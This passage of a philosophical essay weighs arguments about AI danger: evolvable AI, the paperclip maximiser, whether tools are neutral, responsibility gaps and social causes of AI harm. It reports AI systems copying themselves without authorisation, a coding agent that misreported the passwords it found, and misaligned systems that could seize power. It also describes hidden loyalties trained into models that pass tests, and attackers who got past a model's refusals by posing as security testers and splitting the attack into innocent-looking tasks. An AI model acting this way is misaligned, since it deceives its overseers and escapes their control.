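He makes another concession that weakens the comparison with wheat. He finds it rather absurd to ask whether we or wheat is the boss, but when he asks whether the same goes for AI, he answers "Not necessarily", because AI can model every aspect of human behaviour, including the less savoury ones. He also grants that dependence makes us vulnerable, for example to an electromagnetic pulse that destroys our electronics. Since wheat has no model of the farmer, and since dependence carries this risk, the comparison with symbiosis gives us little reason to think we are safe.

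### A founder of the theory takes the opposite view

Szathmáry himself warned in a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that if we fail to act, a new major transition may follow in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". He and his co-authors, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels, call AI systems "evolvable" when their components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* describes their distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

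This worry doesn't depend on AI wanting anything. Agüera y Arcas says AIs have no obligate drives of their own, meaning needs they must satisfy, like our need to eat. But a virus doesn't want anything, and selection still makes it better at spreading. An AI system that could copy itself with small inherited differences might change in the same way if the copies that were harder to delete made more copies of themselves.

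The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close we are to this. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They also think breeding could go wrong under human control. Breeders have to judge a complicated system by its behaviour, so testing may never reveal a rare but catastrophic failure.

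The evidence of copying is worrying, but as they admit, it isn't yet evidence of evolution. Selection can't act on copies that are all identical. They rely heavily on the precautionary principle, and say that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. This rule is too demanding, because several technologies have at least one expert who expects a catastrophe, and it doesn't help us choose between them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the danger but ask for something more practical, a reproducible way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

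So Szathmáry has not shown that a takeover is near. But he and Agüera y Arcas use the same theory, which Szathmáry finds frightening and Agüera y Arcas finds reassuring. The theory describes how independent things become parts of a larger one, but it does not imply that the parts will benefit.

### Does intelligence maximise one thing?

Agüera y Arcas has a separate argument against the best-known story about rogue AI. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a very capable AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible, so it improves the factory, builds more factories, and eventually turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. Agüera y Arcas grants that if intelligence really were the relentless maximising of some quantity, people would be right to fear that AI will lead to our extinction, but he doesn't think intelligence is like that.

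His evidence comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 offered people pairs of gambles on a spinning wheel. As the prizes rose from $4 to $5, the chance of winning fell slightly faster, so the average winnings went down. These invented gambles follow the same pattern:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4.00 | 40% | $1.60 |
| B | $4.40 | 36% | $1.58 |
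| C | $4.80 | 32% | $1.54 |

A person choosing between A and B may think the chances of winning are about the same and take B for its larger prize. She may choose C over B for the same reason. But when she compares A with C, the difference in the chances is hard to ignore, so she picks A. Her preferences are now intransitive, meaning they go in a circle: she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

No single score can explain her choices. Suppose each gamble has a value to her, v, and she always picks the one with the higher value. Then v(B) is greater than v(A), and v(C) is greater than v(B), so v(C) must be greater than v(A). But she chose A over C. Agüera y Arcas compares this to walking uphill all the way and arriving back where you started, as people do on M. C. Escher's impossible staircase.

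He extends the conclusion to ants, bacteria and corporations, though a few gambles can't support so broad a claim. For living things, he also argues that one need can't substitute for another. Extra food doesn't help an animal dying of thirst. He imagines a creature crawling over a tent whose edges touch the ground wherever the creature would starve, freeze or overheat. To survive, it has to stay off the ground but doesn't have to reach the top.

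This describes animals well, and probably most people, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines. Someone with circular preferences can lose money, since she would pay a cent to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to get A back. Designers have a reason to remove such loops from a system that trades or plans for them. Agüera y Arcas could fairly reply that training a system to get a high score doesn't guarantee that it will pursue the score afterwards. But that isn't very reassuring, because we then don't know what it will pursue.

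Abilities are also easy to confuse with aims. Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, quotes Agüera y Arcas as denying that intelligence is a single quantity, because people can be brilliant at one thing and hopeless at another. That point concerns abilities, and a system that is good at chemistry and bad at poetry could still have only one goal.

More importantly, a creature can have circular preferences about small things and firm ones about large things. A woman whose preferences among several gambles are circular will still take any of them over a broken leg. Similarly, a burglar who can't choose consistently between three cars may still steal one every night.

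Agüera y Arcas adds that nothing in a living system can grow without limit. I don't find this reassuring, because growth can do a great deal of damage before it reaches its limit, as it does when locusts multiply until the food runs out.

Harm on a very large scale doesn't require a single goal. If Agüera y Arcas is right, humans don't maximise any one thing, yet we have built enough nuclear weapons to wipe ourselves out and have heated the planet without anyone wanting to. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies a similar idea to AI. He compares AI agents to an invasive species, rather than picturing one fanatical optimiser in a laboratory. Many agents compete, the fitter ones spread, and people gradually lose ground. Agüera y Arcas's argument about preferences doesn't address this version of the risk.

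### Rogue AI on a list of dangers

Agüera y Arcas ranks hostile superintelligence above an asteroid strike but far below nuclear war and climate change. He compares obsessing over asteroids to worrying about a mole on your shoulder while a lorry is coming towards you in your lane. He thinks superintelligence is a more sensible worry, since AI is developing quickly, but he would rather we dismantled nuclear arsenals, restored the carbon balance and reformed the economy than prepared to bomb data centres. He does consider AI-powered disinformation and mass surveillance important, even urgent.

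His case about nuclear weapons is strong. Russia and the United States each keep more than a thousand warheads ready to launch, and he points out that a single mistake could start a war tomorrow. We know how the bombs work and what they do to cities, but nobody can describe an AI catastrophe in comparable detail.

But he treats uncertainty about climate and superintelligence differently. On climate, he says that our models can't tell us whether we are dancing on the edge of a cliff, and he takes this as a reason to act. On superintelligence, he takes the speculative nature of the scenarios as a reason to rank them lower. He could be right about the order, but he gives no probabilities for any of the dangers, so it is hard to see how he arrived at it. Ranking above the asteroid doesn't tell us much either, because no impact comparable to the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs has happened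 in the sixty-six million years since.

His ranking of rogue AI may also become outdated if AI develops as he expects. He wrote much of the chapter in 2024, and in it he predicts that AIs will act more and more as agents: "As their reliability increases, so will their autonomy." An estimate of the danger from a chatbot that answers questions may be quite wrong for a system that can run a business or copy itself onto another computer.

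## Are tools neutral, so that only their users can be dangerous?

Someone who accepts the tool claim could agree with Agüera y Arcas that AI systems will increasingly act on their own and still see no reason to fear them, since a machine that does more would just be a more powerful machine. The philosopher Joseph Pitt carefully defended the tool claim in a 2014 paper, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill".

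### Where in the bridge is the value?

Pitt claims that technological artefacts neither have nor contain values. He takes a value to be a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Only people endorse things, and they make hammers and guns to get what they want.

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument before attacking it. According to Pitt, if objects contained values in any interesting sense, we could identify the values by examining the objects, but we can't. Pitt concludes that objects contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

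Pitt asks us to imagine the blueprint of a road bridge. If the designer's values are in the bridge, he argues, we should be able to point to them. He can point to the arrow that marks the clearance, but that is only a number, like the depth of the roadbed. He can't find values in the finished bridge either. He sees bricks and pavement, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

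The joke about weight is a little unfair, since debts don't weigh anything either. Pitt's question about whose value an object would contain is harder to answer. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a source of prestige, a player may see it as a step towards a professional career, and a student may see in it everything good about the university.

The "trivial sense" covers cases like a concrete ceiling that engineers can cast by a proven method or a cheaper one. Either way, the ceiling reflects how they weighed money against safety. Pitt accepts this, but he says every human decision reflects somebody's values, so we have learned nothing specific to technology.

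He also thinks that people who find values in machines are giving themselves an excuse. In his view, a machine doesn't make anyone do anything, so a killer can't blame the gun.

### The bridges of Long Island

Pitt chose a bridge because of a famous essay, Winner's (1980) *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which argued that a physical object can settle a political question. Winner's best-known example was the work of Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads, parks and bridges. According to Winner, Moses deliberately made some two hundred overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, so that poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, would find it harder to reach his park at Jones Beach. This would segregate the beach without the need for signs or guards.

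Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, found that the story rested on two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who measured some of the bridges decades later. At the time, American parkways banned buses and lorries anyway, apparently with one exception, a road to George Washington's home at Mount Vernon. Long Island also had a railway and many ordinary roads, so black New Yorkers had other ways to reach the beaches.

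The historian Thomas Campanella also doubted the story, so he compared the bridges with others of the period. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) reports that he found an average clearance of 2.73 metres on Moses's Southern State Parkway, against 3.08 and 3.13 metres on two other parkways. Four of the bridges had clearances of less than eight feet, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. Moses therefore built unusually low, which fits the engineer's account, but the measurements don't show why he did it.

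A later government could quickly lift the legal ban on buses, but the low bridges would still keep them out, and raising two hundred bridges would take years and cost a great deal. The planner who measured the bridges believed that Moses had this in mind.

Even if Moses meant the bridge to keep bus passengers from the beach, Pitt can still reply that the prejudice was Moses's and not the bridge's. A lock keeps burglars out after the householder dies, but the wish to keep them out was the householder's. Pitt's reply seems right, but the bus passenger still can't get to the beach, whether or not we say that the bridge has values.

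A less famous example in Winner's essay is closer to Agüera y Arcas's fruit picker. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 and was economical only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Winner didn't think anybody had plotted this. Pitt could rightly say that people chose to develop the harvester and other people chose to buy it. The machine's size and price also helped determine which farmers went out of business, and we would learn very little about that by studying the buyers' characters.

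### A person with a gun

The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought that both sides of the American gun debate wrongly assumed that a person and a gun each stay the same when the person picks up the gun. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Pandora's Hope*, he contrasts the slogan "Guns kill people" with the National Rifle Association's reply that people do. In the slogan, the gun is the source of the killing, while in the reply it is a neutral carrier of the gunman's will.

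Latour thinks tools and their users change each other. A man who wanted only to hurt his enemy may want to kill him once he is holding a gun. Because this aim is new, Latour describes the man and the gun together as a new actor, a "citizen-gun", and says that responsibility for what happens must be shared among all the people and things involved. He thinks the same of flying, which takes planes, airports and ticket counters as well as pilots.

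How much a gun changes its owner seems to vary. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and says it felt like carrying a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the experience of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. Canada wrote that it was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying it. Latour can accept both reports, because he says the effect depends on everything else in a person's life.

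Pitt has a good answer here too, which is that being tempted to do something is different from being forced to do it. Canada could see what the gun was doing to him, which suggests that he could still choose. Dividing responsibility between the gun and its user also creates a practical problem, because no court can punish a gun, and a gunman could blame the gun to reduce his own guilt.

Latour's account explains causes much better than it assigns blame. Fabian Geier, in an essay on AI, calls the gun slogan trivially true but says it misses the point, because people kill much more effectively with guns. He adds that barriers on bridges reduce suicides, even though anyone they stop is free in principle to find another way. If objects merely carried out human will, the barriers should make no difference.

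### Benches, furnaces and designers' reasons

Miller wants to show that some objects really do carry values. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value under three conditions:

- it has a function that involves the value
- it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively
- nothing else would reasonably justify those features

Some cities put high bars across their benches, which stop homeless people from lying down. If the bars have no other purpose, Miller says, the bench embodies hostility to the homeless. He adds that this kind of exclusion works well because most people never notice it. His condition that the bars have no other purpose is hard to apply, however, because a bar also helps someone with bad knees stand up. Two identical benches might therefore embody different values in different cities, or the same bench might embody both.

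Miller answers the question about the stadium by comparing it with money. A banknote is worth five dollars only because people share a belief about it, but its value isn't just one person's opinion. An object also limits what people can sensibly see in it, so nobody would take a dozen shabby benches beside a field as a symbol of a university's greatness.

He thinks the values built into technology matter because objects last. New York's subway has many staircases and few lifts. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system. The staircases remain even though attitudes to disability have changed a great deal since the subway was built.

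Miller's grimmest case comes from the philosopher Eric Katz, who studied the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. The makers added extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did nothing to keep one person's ashes apart from another's. Miller finds it absurd to call these furnaces neutral. He also responds to Pitt's charge about excuses by arguing that calling technology neutral can itself be an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, defended himself by saying that he had dealt only with technical matters, and weapons dealers say that they merely supply tools.

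Pitt could reply that Miller's test is about people, because asking whether anything else justifies a feature means asking about the designer's reasons, and the furnace's builders were guilty because they knew what it was for. Miller thinks this makes the case against building the furnace too weak, since it encourages engineers to weigh the good uses against the bad. But an engineer can also conclude that there are no good uses worth weighing. Miller has shown that designers' values leave recognisable traces that go on affecting people long after the designers are dead. Whether we say that the object itself "has" those values may be largely a choice of words.

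### Asbestos has no values

Even if Pitt is right that objects have no values, it doesn't follow that danger lies only in people, as the tool claim says. Asbestos has no values, and many of the builders who fitted it wanted to protect against fire, but its fibres cause cancer in people who inhale them. Some manufacturers later hid the evidence, which was a human wrong, but the fibres were dangerous before that evidence existed.

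Someone who believes tools are neutral might blame the makers' ignorance, but the makers would then need perfect foresight, not just ordinary care, to avoid blame. Blaming them also gives us no reason to watch the people and ignore the material.

### The nut behind the wheel

Road safety in the United States is a good example of what happens when a society stops looking only at users. Until the 1960s, carmakers and many safety campaigners blamed crashes mainly on bad driving. In a popular joke, the most dangerous part of a car was "the nut behind the wheel". Ralph Nader attacked the design of the cars themselves in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), and in 1966 Congress passed a law letting the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles.

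William Haddon, the doctor who first ran the new federal safety programme, thought of injuries as happening when more energy reaches the body than it can bear. This view directed attention to what happens after a driver makes a mistake. In many older cars, a frontal crash could push the rigid steering column into the driver's chest, whereas a column that collapses protects drunk and sober drivers equally well.

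In 1966, about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, a fall of four fifths. Yearly deaths fell from almost 51,000 to an estimated 36,640, although Americans now drive more than three and a half times as far.

Better vehicles explain only part of this. NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, with the yearly figure rising from 115 to 27,621. The agency's model estimates how many people would have died if their vehicles had lacked the technologies (Federal Register, 2015). According to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), NHTSA did not estimate the effect of changes to roads or of efforts to change drivers' behaviour, so the study gives no official breakdown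 of how much cars, roads and people each contributed.

We can get a rough idea by adding the lives saved in 2012 to the 33,782 people who did die that year:

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1966 | 5.5 |
| 2012, without the vehicle technologies | about 2.1 |
| 2012, actual | 1.14 |
| 2025, early estimate | 1.10 |

Even without the technologies, then, the rate would have dropped from 5.5 to about 2.1. The likely reasons include safer roads, faster medical care and less drunk driving. The technologies cut the remaining rate by about 45 per cent, from 2.1 to 1.14, which is only about a fifth of the total fall between 1966 and 2012. But there is no single correct share, because each improvement removes a percentage of the deaths the others have left, so its share depends on the order in which we count them. If we count the same 45 per cent cut first, it takes the rate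 from 5.5 to about 3.0, which is more than half of the total fall.

It is also hard to separate the car's contribution to safety from the driver's. Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, more than half, but a belt works only if somebody wears it. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) describes deciding to break the law by not buckling up, then having to put up with a flashing light and a piercing alarm. American manufacturers went further in 1974, when many new cars would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated this so much that later that year Congress stopped the government from requiring it. Belt use rose a great deal only after states began to make it compulsory in the 1980s.

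Other changes, such as collapsible steering columns, air bags and stronger door locks, saved the remaining lives, about 284,000, and most of them work without any action by the driver. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars take more risks, which cancels out the benefit and endangers pedestrians. Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect.

A society can make a dangerous tool much less deadly without making its users better people. Latour's favourite example was the speed bump. According to a summary by FutureLearn, an online course provider, the bump changes the driver's reason for slowing down from concern for other people to concern for his own suspension. It therefore works even on a driver who doesn't care about anyone else on the street.

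Engineers made cars safer by studying steering columns. Supporters of the tool claim can correctly point out that engineers and legislators are people, so people made the cars safer. But anyone who had taken "fear people and not machines" as advice about prevention would have kept urging drivers to be careful instead of studying the car.

### Who answers for a robot?

The best reason for calling AI a tool may be to keep people responsible for it, which has little to do with danger. In "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that we should not describe robots as persons or make them legally or morally responsible for what they do. She reasoned that people own robots completely and decide their goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding how they acquire their intelligence. If we treat a robot as a person, its owners and makers can blame it and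 escape responsibility. Bryson also feared that people who spent too much concern on machines would have less for one another.

She later regretted the title. She had used "slave" to mean an owned servant that isn't a person, but readers could hardly separate the word from the history of human slavery. She could make her argument without the word. She thinks it would be wrong to own a person, so we shouldn't build machines to which we would owe what we owe to people.

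Her worry about responsibility was realistic. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, objected that firms could use this status to avoid liability, and that victims couldn't get compensation from a robot with no money.

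A small Canadian case shows how a company can be tempted to deny responsibility for its AI. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. When he took the airline to a tribunal, the airline denied liability for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. In 2024 it ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

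Bryson's argument about who should answer for a machine is strong, but it doesn't imply that the machine is harmless. A zoo is responsible for its tiger because the tiger is dangerous and can't be responsible for itself.

### Matthias's gap

Geier thinks AI differs importantly from a gun or even a bomb because it picks its own way to a goal, and so can go wrong while working exactly as designed. A gun affects the world in one way, which its makers fixed, and a person chooses when to use it. Firms often buy AI to replace human operators, so the victim of an error may also struggle to find anyone with the power and time to correct it. A traveller on a no-fly list, for example, may meet only officials who don't know why he is on it.

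The philosopher Andreas Matthias had drawn a more radical conclusion in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. When an ordinary machine hurts someone, we can usually hold the manufacturer responsible, or the operator if he ignored the manual. But a machine that learns from experience changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, and neither its makers nor its operator can predict what it will learn. Matthias argued that it would then be unjust to hold either of them responsible. He called this the "responsibility gap" and thought that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

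Imagine a hospital lift that learns to keep average waiting times short. Few people call it from the fourth floor at night, so it begins to serve that floor last. One night a nurse waits there for several minutes with a patient who needs surgery. The programmers wrote a sensible learning rule, the hospital followed the instructions, and nobody decided to neglect the fourth floor.

One reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. A dog owner knows that dogs bite, even if he can't predict whom his dog will bite. The lift's programmers could have realised that a system that minimises only the average wait would serve a quiet floor poorly, and could have set a maximum wait. This reply rules out many supposed gaps. It is less convincing for an AI agent with access to a company's whole network, because the agent's possible actions are too many to list.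 Recent incidents also suggest that agents sometimes surprise careful developers.

We can also blame someone for releasing a machine she knew she couldn't predict. Whether this is fair depends on the risk. Parents can't predict what their children will do at thirty, and nobody thinks they were reckless to have them. A company that gives an unpredictable system control of a power station deserves much more blame, especially if it could have tried the system somewhere less important.

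The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that somebody could accept responsibility for military robots in advance. An officer would agree, as a condition of her rank, to answer for whatever the machines did. Victims would then know who was accountable. But if the officer couldn't have foreseen or prevented the harm, she seems to have agreed to take the blame without being guilty.

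Strict liability is an older legal solution, under which someone must pay for harm even if they weren't at fault. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, which reached the House of Lords in 1868, a mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through old mine shafts that he didn't know about and flooded his neighbour's mine. The mill owner still had to pay, because he had brought the water onto his land and it had escaped. A court could hold the owner or developer of a learning machine liable in a similar way. The victim would get compensation, and the company would have a reason to make the machine safer, even where nobody could prove negligence.

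Strict liability works only if victims can identify the company and the company can pay. A firm worth ten million pounds can't pay for a billion pounds of damage, so it may take too little care unless the law also makes it buy insurance. Strict liability also doesn't establish who is morally to blame. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that people who suffer serious harm often want a culprit to punish, and that a robot's victims may find no one who deserves punishment.

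In many countries, the keeper of a tiger has to pay for the harm it does even if he was careful and the cage was sound. This rule, called strict liability, exists because tigers are dangerous even when their keepers are careful. A supporter of the tool claim may welcome strict liability for AI because it makes a person or a company answer for everything a machine does. But if AI needs the rule for the same reason tigers do, then some of the danger is in the AI.

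He could try to avoid this by comparing AI with a toaster instead. Manufacturers in many countries must pay for injuries from defective toasters even without proof of negligence, partly because they can spread the cost over all their customers. Nobody concludes from this that we should fear toasters. The European Union has extended this kind of liability to software. But the victim must show that the product was defective, and it is hard to say what counts as a defect in a machine that people bought because it works out for itself what to do.

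## Are fears of AI really fears of employers, owners and governments?

Many people worry about what an employer or a government will do with AI, and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks this worry explains most of the fear of AI. In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, excerpted on kottke.org, he said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He argued that no technology is fundamentally about putting people out of work, and that companies lay people off to cut costs, using whatever technology helps them do it.

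*Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2023) quotes a later essay in which Chiang compared AI to McKinsey, the management consultancy, and asked how to stop it from serving as "capital's willing executioners". In *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, Klein (2023) added that there is also plenty to fear when the state controls a technology. Together, these views cover most of the social-flaw claim. Unlike the tool claim, the social-flaw claim doesn't assume a wicked or careless user, since competition can leave an employer little choice, as on the fruit farm.

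### The company as a runaway machine

In 2017, Elon Musk told a version of Bostrom's paperclip story in which an AI built to pick strawberries covers the Earth in strawberry fields. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) suggests that technologists find this believable because they have seen their own companies behave this way. Start-ups also try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

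Chiang says that the strawberry-picking AI lacks "insight", the ability to ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. A company's managers have this ability as individuals, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that we need to worry about Google's hold over online business, not about its AI laboratory, DeepMind.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted the comparison, and pointed out that everyone at Facebook knows people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it. However, he denied that the similarity has any bearing on whether a dangerous machine is possible, just as the similarity between stars and fusion power plants doesn't show that such plants are impossible.

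Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was mainly attacking capitalism. That is a fair reading of the 2021 interview, but the remark about DeepMind does dismiss a worry about AI, and the comparison can't justify it. If anything, the comparison makes the machine look worse, because a company acts through employees who can leak documents, strike or refuse an order, and a machine that did their work would remove those checks.

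### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

Other critics think the fear of rogue AI is itself harmful because it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They accuse companies of using imaginary catastrophes to misdirect regulators. Their description of chatbots as enormous Magic 8 Balls has aged badly, but the harms they list don't depend on it. In *AI doomsday scenarios obscure production outrages of today* (2018), Otsuki looks further down the supply chain, to mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo where Amnesty International found children as young as seven working.

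In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into causal steps. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment and lets technology executives dominate policy debates, which draws attention from present harms. They dispute the first step. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the funding and the talk of extinction. Uuk isn't neutral, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. Still, critics who make the distraction argument would need evidence that the talk came before the increase in funding and helped cause it.

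Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether doomsday stories make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. A control group read no headlines, while the other participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to human survival, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

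The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with distraction, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants in that experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

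This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one thing makes ordinary readers worry less about another. But five headlines are limited exposure, and the experiments didn't cover the people who set budgets and write laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on funding, regulation and institutional agendas as open questions. A parliament with time for only one AI bill may have to choose between two concerns even if people can hold both.

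Even if talk of an AI catastrophe distracts people from other problems, that doesn't make the catastrophe any less likely. A doctor who spends the whole appointment on a patient's heart may neglect the knee, but the heart could still be failing. *Big bang, low bar* disagrees with a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The paper argues that even an improbable disaster can deserve attention if it would be bad enough.

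### Spies, police and bosses

In some cases, the harm begins with what people want. The automated cyberattacks that the Singapore Consensus mentions were part of an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to the company, a group backed by the Chinese state used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, while the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

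Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for them to check this account. The company admitted that passwords the agent reported finding sometimes didn't work, and that it sometimes presented public information as secret.

States spied on each other long before computers, so the motive didn't come from AI. AI reduced the number of skilled people the spies needed. They probably wouldn't have needed a cover story for hackers they employed, but Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The attackers therefore had to pretend that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and to split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent.

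Surveillance supports the social-flaw claim at least as well. In 2019, Human Rights Watch published its analysis of a phone app that prompted police in Xinjiang to investigate people for things as ordinary as using too much electricity. Officials had decided that this was suspicious, and they decided what happened to the people the app flagged.

In the same year, the news site The Verge obtained a letter in which an Amazon lawyer described how the company tracked the pace of its warehouse workers. The system generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, although Amazon said supervisors could override it. At one Baltimore warehouse, the company had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in a little over a year. Managers had set the quotas, and a kinder employer could have used the same records to find which shelves were hard to reach.

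### Who stopped hiring the beginners?

The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment in jobs that AI could partly do, such as programming and customer service. In an August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

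Remote work may explain some of this gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can also do from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose senior staff work from home may have less reason to hire beginners. And once a firm lets employees in Ohio do a job from home, it may decide to hire someone in Bangalore who would do it for less.

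In the first version of the study, from 2025, the decline remained when the economists left out jobs that people can do remotely, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But remote work and chatbots spread within a few years of each other and affected many of the same occupations, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

If remote work turns out to be the main reason employers stopped hiring beginners, AI played little part. If AI is the main reason, a supporter of the social-flaw claim can still say, correctly, that employers chose to do this and could have trained beginners instead. But employers presumably liked low costs just as much in 2019, when they were still hiring beginners. A motive that stays the same can't by itself explain a change in behaviour, so the explanation must also include the technology that made young staff easier to do without.

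### When a ruler needs fewer people

Rulers, like employers, can't do everything themselves. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, discusses how coups work without AI as well as what AI might change. Davidson had written a report on the subject, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that AI could remove the need for cooperation that stopped the hardliners. As AI systems take over the work of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, each person they replace is one fewer who can refuse an order. It then matters a great deal whom the systems obey, and the report describes three ways in which a tiny group could end up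 in control:

- A head of state could deploy military and government systems that are openly loyal to him and not to the law.
- Somebody inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model. The model would behave well in tests, and might pass the loyalty on when it helped to build its successors.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves, which would give them the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers.

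The most obvious criticism is that such a coup is a long way off. Clever software doesn't make mutinous soldiers obey a ruler, and armies may be slow to replace them. Davidson and his co-authors describe systems more capable than today's, so their argument is a reason to make rules before armies automate, but it doesn't show that a coup is near.

AI could also help the defenders. A plotter gains much less if parliament, the courts and rival companies have systems as good as his. The report allows for this, since it recommends sharing access to powerful systems among several independent bodies. Besides this institutional change, it recommends that developers change the AI itself by training models to refuse to help with coups, and that auditors search the models for hidden loyalties.

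Anyone who used AI to stage a coup would also have to trust it. In the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that such a person would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because he couldn't easily use people to control them. A dictator who had replaced his disloyal guards with AI would have nobody to call if it stopped obeying him. So a human abuse of power could lead to the rogue AI that Chiang told his readers not to worry about.

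### Losing control without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without anyone plotting to take it. Their argument also does not depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, questions that leap, among other steps, in two well-known predictions of catastrophe.

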